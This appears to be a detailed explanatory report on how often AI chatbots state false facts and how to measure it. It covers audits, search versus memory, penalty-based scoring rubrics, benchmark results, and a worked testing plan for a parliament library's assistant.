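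In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported finding 39 major errors over five months of asking Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims it was about to check. It didn't publish the total number of answers, so the error rate can't be calculated. Most of the errors were about images and videos, such as calling a fake photograph real. A few concerned institutions. One Gemini model attributed statements about flag displays to City of York Council, which had not made them. Grok falsely claimed that Zohran Mamdani had made a remark about Britain. After Full Fact published a correction, Grok corrected this but then denied that Mamdani was mayor of New York.

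OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used their developer interfaces, which differ from the products most people use. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. But Google retested the claims after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors. By then Full Fact's corrections were online, so the retest doesn't show how the website would have answered when the claims were new.

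Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a more systematic test, in which the charity put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. It scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many were reliable, but recurring errors included presenting old policies or figures as current and applying the rules of one part of the UK to all of it. In an undated test, the consumer organisation Which? similarly found that ChatGPT sent people with lost pensions to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists.

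Searching can also bring back false claims generated by another model. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation of voter guides that chatbots wrote before the midterm elections. The guides contained fictional races and wrong congressional districts, and some chatbots repeated misinformation from AI-generated websites. Huo's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports better results from a test by NPR and NewsGuard, in which chatbots mostly rejected false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

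These audits are good evidence that errors still reach users of assistants that can search, but they reveal little about how much search helps, because the auditors didn't ask the same assistants the same questions with search switched off.

### How much memory still matters

Some people argue that errors of memory no longer matter much now that models can look things up. Hu and colleagues' results with fixed documents support this view. From memory, GPT-5.4-mini answered 35.4% of the questions correctly and Qwen3.8-27B only 16.7%. When both received only the right documents, the gap nearly disappeared, with scores of 70.8% and 70.1%.

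Others reply that a model still needs knowledge and calibration to search at the right time and for the right things. When the same two models had to find the documents themselves, GPT-5.4-mini scored 58.3% and Qwen 40.3%. Switching Qwen to OpenAI's search service closed little of the gap. Knowledge may have helped GPT-5.4-mini identify pages about the wrong subject, or it may just have been better trained to use search tools. Amani and colleagues found that models take most of the words in their search queries from the conversation and earlier results rather than from memory. This suggests that knowledge matters more for judging results than for writing queries.

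The case for calibration is easier to quantify. Suppose a model searches only when it claims not to know the answer, and that searching always succeeds. Its final accuracy is then the share of facts it looks up, plus the share it claims to know multiplied by its accuracy on those. With the FinDendro percentages, treated as if they covered the same facts, this gives

$$\text{GPT-5: } 0.62 + 0.38 \times 0.95 \approx 98\%$$

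$$\text{Qwen3.5-9B: } 0.31 + 0.69 \times 0.40 \approx 59\%$$

Even with a perfect search tool, the Qwen model would get two facts in five wrong, because it wouldn't search when it needed to. GPT-5 underestimates what it knows, which would only lead to some unnecessary searches.

A developer could avoid this problem by making the model search every time. Luna searched for all 1,747 prompts when using OpenAI's tool in that part of Walters and colleagues' study, and its accuracy was high. But with a poor search service, constant searching could replace correct answers from memory with wrong ones, as it apparently did for GPT-5.4. The model then has to judge whether a page is more reliable than its memory.

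Models are only moderately good at that kind of judgement. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested whether 14 models could detect false details inserted into factual texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro was accurate about 84% of the time, but most of the others scored between 50% and 70%, and guessing would score 50%. Web search improved detection only partly, and the model's own ability limited the improvement.

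The formula for accuracy with search helps reconcile the two positions. When search nearly always leads to the right answer, $r$ is close to 1 and the model's memory has little effect. This is probably true of the current head of a national ministry, provided that the model opens an up-to-date page. For the director of a small society in 1996, $r$ may be close to zero, because the only record is an annual report that nobody has scanned. The model's memory is likely to be empty too, for the same reason. Search therefore helps least with some of the facts that models are most likely to invent, and for those the only good answer is that the model couldn't find the name.

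## Tests that expose these errors before release

A model may invent a name whenever someone asks for the treasurer of a small society, but a developer who tests it on multiple-choice questions about capital cities, and counts only the correct answers, will find almost nothing wrong with it. Whether a test reveals this problem depends on how wrong answers are scored, which questions it includes, what form the answers take, and how well it controls for luck and grading mistakes.

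### The penalty for a wrong answer

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for an abstention, and takes away $L$ points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right, giving it adds $q - L(1-q)$ points on average. Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means

$$q > \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

The threshold $t$ is how likely an answer must be to be correct before a model should give it. Accuracy has no penalty for wrong answers, so its threshold is zero and any guess is worth making. The net score has a penalty of $L = 1$, which gives a threshold of 50%. Penalties of 3 and 9 give thresholds of 75% and 90%.

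A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving $t$ points for an abstention, one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. A model should then answer only if $q$ is above $t$. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% credit, for example, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

Some popular measures have a threshold that is harder to see. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, report an F1 score for Google's closed-book test, FACTS Parametric. F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions. With $c$ correct answers from $m$ attempts at $n$ questions, it works out as

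$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{n+m}$$

Answering one more question raises a model's F1, on average, if the answer's chance of being right is more than half the current F1. GPT-5's F1 was 59.7%, so any guess with more than about a 30% chance of being right would have helped, on average.

The choice of measure can change the ranking. On FACTS Parametric, OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of questions correctly and declined 1.9%, while GPT-5 answered 55.7% correctly and declined 13.3%. o3 therefore got about 41% wrong and GPT-5 about 31%. o3 is slightly ahead on accuracy, but GPT-5 is ahead by 2 points on F1 and by about 9 on the net score.

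### Telling the model how it will be scored

A model can't adjust its caution to a penalty that only the grader knows about. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state in the question how the test scores wrong answers and abstentions. In February 2026 they tested four leading models on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first without a rubric and then with rubrics for penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

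They also tested whether each scoring method would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. The table shows scores per 100 questions, first without this check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | Net score, no rubric | Accuracy, rubric stated | Net score, rubric stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
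| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

Without a rubric, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted to top an accuracy ranking would leave it out. But the check also raised every model's net score, so penalising errors is enough to make it worthwhile, even if the model isn't told about the penalty. With a rubric, the check helped at every penalty, including zero.

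Because the model is instructed never to abstain at zero penalty, Kalai and colleagues replaced the check in that case with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The accuracy gain of 1 or 2 points comes from that choice, not from abstaining.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A score of $c - Li$, where $i$ is the number of wrong answers, is negative exactly when

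$$\frac{c}{c+i} < \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Even when the models were told to answer only if they were more than 90% sure, fewer than 90% of each model's answers were correct. In all but one case, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't abstain enough.

A rubric can also show that a cautious model knows more than its accuracy suggests. In the same study, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of SimpleQA questions correctly without a rubric and abstained on 63.2%, while the older o4-mini got 20.6% right and abstained on 2.6%. With a rubric instruction to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so the newer model had scored lower only because it guessed less.

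Few widely used tests work this way. Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gives very little. They also concede that users rarely state a threshold, so tests without a rubric are closer to ordinary use. A developer needs both kinds to see what a model does by default and whether instructions can make it more careful.

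### What AA-Omniscience shows in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking company where Jackson and colleagues developed AA-Omniscience, released a revised version in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads the results page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so the model gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. It failed to answer 21% correctly, including that 12%, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining, is about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

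Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%. LFM3-1.7B is third at 8%, though judging by its name it has only 1.7 billion weights. A small model can get a low rate by declining to answer most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, even if those are nearly all the questions.

The two Gemini models' net scores can't be above 64, the third-highest on the page. Since their hallucination rate is 4%, their accuracy can't be above about 65%. They therefore answer fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, but they give false answers to at most 4% of all questions, which is no more than a third of Fable 5.2's share.

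Which model is preferable depends on what a false answer costs. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5.2's answers would score $79 - 3 \times 12 = 43$. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would beat that if it answered at least half the questions correctly. (This treats the answers as fixed, whereas a model that knew about the larger penalty might abstain more.)

Models have improved quickly on this test. When Jackson and colleagues launched it in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best models scored only slightly above zero. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, so it gave wrong answers to about 24% of all the questions. Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to 12% of a harder set of questions.

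The revised set is harder because Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions, which nearly all strong models now answer correctly. Such questions cost money to run but barely help distinguish models. If two models answer the same 40 of 100 questions correctly and differ by 10 percentage points on the other 60, their overall scores differ by only 6 points. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original.

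Removing questions that a model answers correctly lowers its net score even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20. Its net score is 40. If the test drops 30 of the questions it got right, the model's net score falls to about 14, because it now has 30 right and 20 wrong out of 70. Its hallucination rate stays at 50%, since that measure leaves out correct answers. Net scores from the two versions of AA-Omniscience are therefore not directly comparable.

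The same feature of the hallucination rate can make a more knowledgeable model look worse. Take 100 questions with 79 right, 12 wrong and 9 abstentions, roughly Fable 5.2's result. If the model answers one more question correctly instead of abstaining, its hallucination rate rises from 12/21 to 12/20, or from 57% to 60%. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy counts for 10% of the company's overall ranking and the hallucination rate for 5%. The extra correct answer therefore lowers the model's combined score on the two measures slightly, from 10.04 to 10.00 points. The share of all questions answered wrongly doesn't have this flaw, and a developer can report it alongside accuracy.

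### Choosing questions that models get wrong

Cheng and colleagues built FACTS Parametric to stay difficult. They started with questions that many people ask, chose the least common topics among them, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro find an answer to each with web search. They kept a question only if a Wikipedia page supported the answer. They then gave the questions to five strong downloadable models that had no access to search, and discarded every question that any of them answered correctly.

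This method, called adversarial selection, lowers every model's score. The five models used as filters would score close to zero on the remaining questions. Other models' scores fall less, depending on how often they fail on the same questions as the filter models. Shared failures are more likely between models from the same developer. Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on about 22% of FACTS Parametric, but that figure doesn't estimate how often it misleads ordinary users, who also ask easier questions. The method is useful for comparing models and for finding the kinds of question on which they need to improve.

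Adversarial selection also collects mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 2% of the original questions have a wrong answer in the key, and the filter models all fail on 20% of the others. Models that know the right answer will also appear to fail when the key is wrong, so nearly all the faulty questions survive the filter. Their share of the final test is then

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.20} \approx 9\%$$

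Three people checked every question and answer in FACTS Parametric. They confirmed that Wikipedia supported each answer, and they rejected disputed facts and questions with more than one right answer. Another person reviewed any corrections. This checking makes the test more reliable, but it probably also removes questions about founding dates that institutions have changed.

Correcting the answer key, as SimpleQA Verified does for SimpleQA, usually raises scores. These corrections matter more as models improve. If 5% of the key is wrong, a model that truly errs on 40% of questions will appear to err on about 43%, which hardly matters. A model that truly errs on 2% will appear to err on about 7%, so most of its apparent errors will be mistakes in the key.

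### Multiple choice and free text

In *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025), the UK Health Security Agency tested how the form of a question affects the result. A language model wrote 8,090 multiple-choice questions from 687 government documents on public health, each with one correct option and six wrong ones. For a reviewed sample of 760, the researchers also removed the options and had the tested models answer in their own words, without search. Another model judged whether each answer agreed with the official guidance.

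| Model | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 92% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 70% |
| o1 | 91% | 74% |
| o3-mini | 88% | 70% |
| Phi-4 14B | 86% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 18% |

Five people with search engines and about two minutes per question scored 88% on the multiple-choice version. The best models beat that score, but no model reached 75% in free text. GPT-4.5 led o3-mini by 4 points in multiple choice and trailed it by 11 in free text, so a developer who relied on multiple choice would have picked the wrong model for a chat assistant.

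Multiple-choice questions test whether a model recognises an answer, which is easier than recalling it, as the WikiProfile results showed. They also let a model rule out wrong options. Difficulty with recall doesn't explain the whole gap in scores, because the models often added recommendations that weren't in the official guidance, and the judge could mark an answer wrong for that. Both failures matter in answers about an institution. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but seeing the options should still give models an advantage.

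Multiple-choice tests can completely hide hallucinations when the right response is to say that no record exists. If a question lists four possible titles for a report that nobody wrote, the model doesn't have to invent one, and including "no such report" as an option suggests the right answer.

Harris and colleagues also report that human reviewers found about 5.5% of 800 questions ambiguous or invalid, usually because a second option was as good as the official answer. Models still got about 60% of the flawed questions right, so the researchers put the highest achievable score at about 97%.

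### Wording, luck, grading and leaks

The wording of a question can suggest a false answer. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 disputed historical events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, they wrote one account that follows mainstream scholarship and another that follows a documented distortion, such as a government's denial. They then asked five medium-sized models for 11 kinds of text, including plain answers, museum labels and speeches.

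With neutral requests, between 10.6% and 31.6% of the texts were not closer to the scholarly account. Some were inventions. One model, asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957, described a dam breach that drowned villages, when the real event was an explosion in a tank of radioactive waste. When the researchers explicitly requested the distorted version, the share rose to between 80.7% and 96.9%.

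The second result mostly shows that the models did what the prompt asked. Someone using a library's assistant is more likely to include a false assumption by accident. "Did the committee publish a report on herring in 1987?" is neutral, but "What did the committee's 1987 report on herring recommend?" assumes that the report exists. Asking a model both questions shows how much the assumption changes its answer.

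A single correct answer can also be luck. If a model answers a particular question falsely 20% of the time, one attempt has a 20% chance of revealing the problem, and five attempts have a 67% chance. Artificial Analysis runs each AA-Omniscience question only once, which is reasonable for an average over 3,000 questions but too few to judge the model's reliability on any one of them.

Repeated attempts are no substitute for more questions, because a model that fails a question once is likely to fail it again. If the correlation between attempts is $\rho$, then $n$ questions asked $m$ times each give about as much information about the overall error rate as

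$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

separate questions. With a correlation of 0.8, asking 200 questions five times is worth about 238 questions, not 1,000.

Most large tests use a language model as the grader, and graders can disagree widely. Ortu and colleagues had three models judge the same texts. Of GPT-4.1-mini's responses to neutral requests, one judge rated 8.3% non-factual and another 28.2%. All three ranked the same model best and the same model worst out of five, so the grading was more reliable for ranking models than for measuring error rates. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores rose slightly after it made the grading of several tests more robust in August, even though the models hadn't changed.

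Grading mistakes matter most when a model is rarely wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers are false, and a grader catches 95% of the false answers but also rejects 3% of the good ones. It will flag about 29 of each, so the measured error rate will be 5.8% when the true rate is 3%. People should therefore check every answer the grader flags, plus a random sample of those it accepts.

Public questions can also leak into training data, and a model may then memorise the answers. A developer can detect this by keeping some questions private and comparing scores on the two sets. Cheng and colleagues keep half of FACTS Parametric private. For AA-Omniscience v1.1, Artificial Analysis compared public and private scores across 86 models. Leaks don't seem to have inflated the public scores, which were 0.2 points lower on average than the private ones. The two sets of scores also had a correlation of 0.991,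 but this is weaker evidence because the correlation would stay high even if every model gained 10 points from leaked questions.

### A test for a parliament library's assistant

Suppose a parliamentary library wants to offer an assistant that answers questions about the parliament's history. The assistant runs on a commercial model and can search the library's catalogue and digitised records. Before releasing it, librarians write 200 questions in each of five groups.

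| Group | Example | What the answer key has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Founding facts | When did the Fisheries Committee begin? | Whether the vote that created it or its first meeting counts as the beginning |
| Officeholders by year | Who chaired it in 1987? | Who held the post for the whole year |
| Complete lists | Who has chaired it since 1990, and when? | Every name and both dates of each term |
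| Published figures | How much did the parliament spend in 1994? | Whether the first or the revised accounts apply |
| Non-existent documents | What did the committee's 1987 report on herring recommend? | That no such report exists |

Scoring groups of questions separately matters because a model can do well on one group and badly on another. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models. It included questions about things a model can't know, such as fictional entities, private records and events after its knowledge cutoff, and questions about facts that models tend to get wrong or confuse. The model rankings for these two groups had a correlation of only 0.46. Llama 3.3 70B had a lower error rate than Gemini 3 Pro on the first group (6.2% versus 12.8%) but a higher one on the second (19.8% versus 16.3%).

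For officeholders, the librarians choose years on both sides of each change, so that a model that always gives the same name for an office will get some questions wrong. They ask about little-known committees as well as famous ones. For lists, they count false names and omissions separately, because one false name makes the whole answer wrong, while an omission makes it incomplete. If a committee has had nine chairs and the assistant names seven people, six of them correctly, 86% of its names are right, but it has named only 67% of the chairs.

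The last group has 100 questions about invented documents and 100 about real ones with similar titles. Without the real documents, an assistant that always replied "I can't find that report" would get a perfect score. Some invented reports are attributed to real committees and others to invented ones, because a familiar name may make the model less likely to abstain. The librarians check catalogues and paper indexes before they treat a document as non-existent.

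The library then runs every question with search switched off, with search working normally, and with a search tool that returns no results. Comparing the results helps locate the fault.

| Search off | Search on | Search returns nothing | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Abstains | Search corrects a failure of memory |
| Right | Wrong | Right | A misleading page displaced a correct memory |
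| Abstains | Right | Wrong | The model guesses after a failed search |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The record is hard to find, the model ignores it, or the key is wrong |

These are only starting points, and the librarians still need the search log to see which pages the model received and opened. The third run is easy to overlook because search usually returns something during development. After release, the catalogue may go offline or the record may exist only on paper. The assistant should then say that it found nothing. If it answers from memory, the librarians count that as a fault even when the answer is right, because the reader has no source to check.

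The library can choose the penalty by comparing the time a correct answer saves with the time a false one wastes. If a correct answer saves a reader ten minutes and a false one wastes half an hour of a librarian's time, $L$ is 3 and the assistant should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Because the library writes the system prompt, it can state this rubric there and keep it after release, which largely meets the objection that users don't mention a threshold. The librarians should also test the assistant without the rubric to check whether the rubric reduces errors.

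The testers word each question neutrally and, where possible, ask it again with a false assumption built in. They also repeat a sample of the questions several times. A language model grades the answers, and librarians check the grades. The FinDendro results suggest that an assistant can be badly wrong about whether it knows an answer, so asking it is not a reliable substitute for these tests, though it would take less work.

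### How many questions are enough

Suppose the assistant gives 12 false answers to the 200 questions about officeholders with search on. The observed error rate is 6%, but another 200 questions of the same kind would probably give a different figure. The Wilson interval, which Harris and colleagues also use, gives a range for the underlying rate:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

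Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of questions and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat{p} = 0.06$ and $n = 200$, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 10%. If the library's limit is 5%, this result doesn't show whether the assistant meets it.

A test can find no errors even when the assistant makes some. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 questions is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so a perfect result on 300 questions is compatible with an error rate of almost 1%. An assistant that answers 20,000 questions a year could then give up to 200 false answers. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the library would need about 3,000 questions without an error.

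Comparing two versions of the assistant takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones. Suppose a new version corrects 10 of the old version's 12 errors and makes 2 new ones, leaving 4. The intervals for their error rates overlap, at 3.5–10% for the old version and 0.8–5% for the new one. But the two versions differ on only 12 questions, and the new one is better on 10 of them. If neither version were better, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. The paired comparison therefore gives fairly good evidence of an improvement, even though the intervals overlap.

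The library also needs to look at each group separately. An overall error rate of 4% on 1,000 questions could mean 40 errors spread evenly across the groups, or 40 errors all in the 200 questions about non-existent documents, a 20% error rate for that group. But five groups and three search settings make 15 results, and one or two of them may look unusually good or bad by chance. The librarians should repeat a surprising result with new questions before acting on it.

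These intervals account only for random variation in which questions are included in the test. If the librarians chose difficult questions, readers will see fewer errors than the test suggests, so a random sample of real enquiries makes a useful sixth group. Once someone has changed the system prompt to fix the 12 known errors, a better score on the same 200 questions may show only that those 12 are fixed. The library should therefore hold back some questions in every group until the final version is ready.
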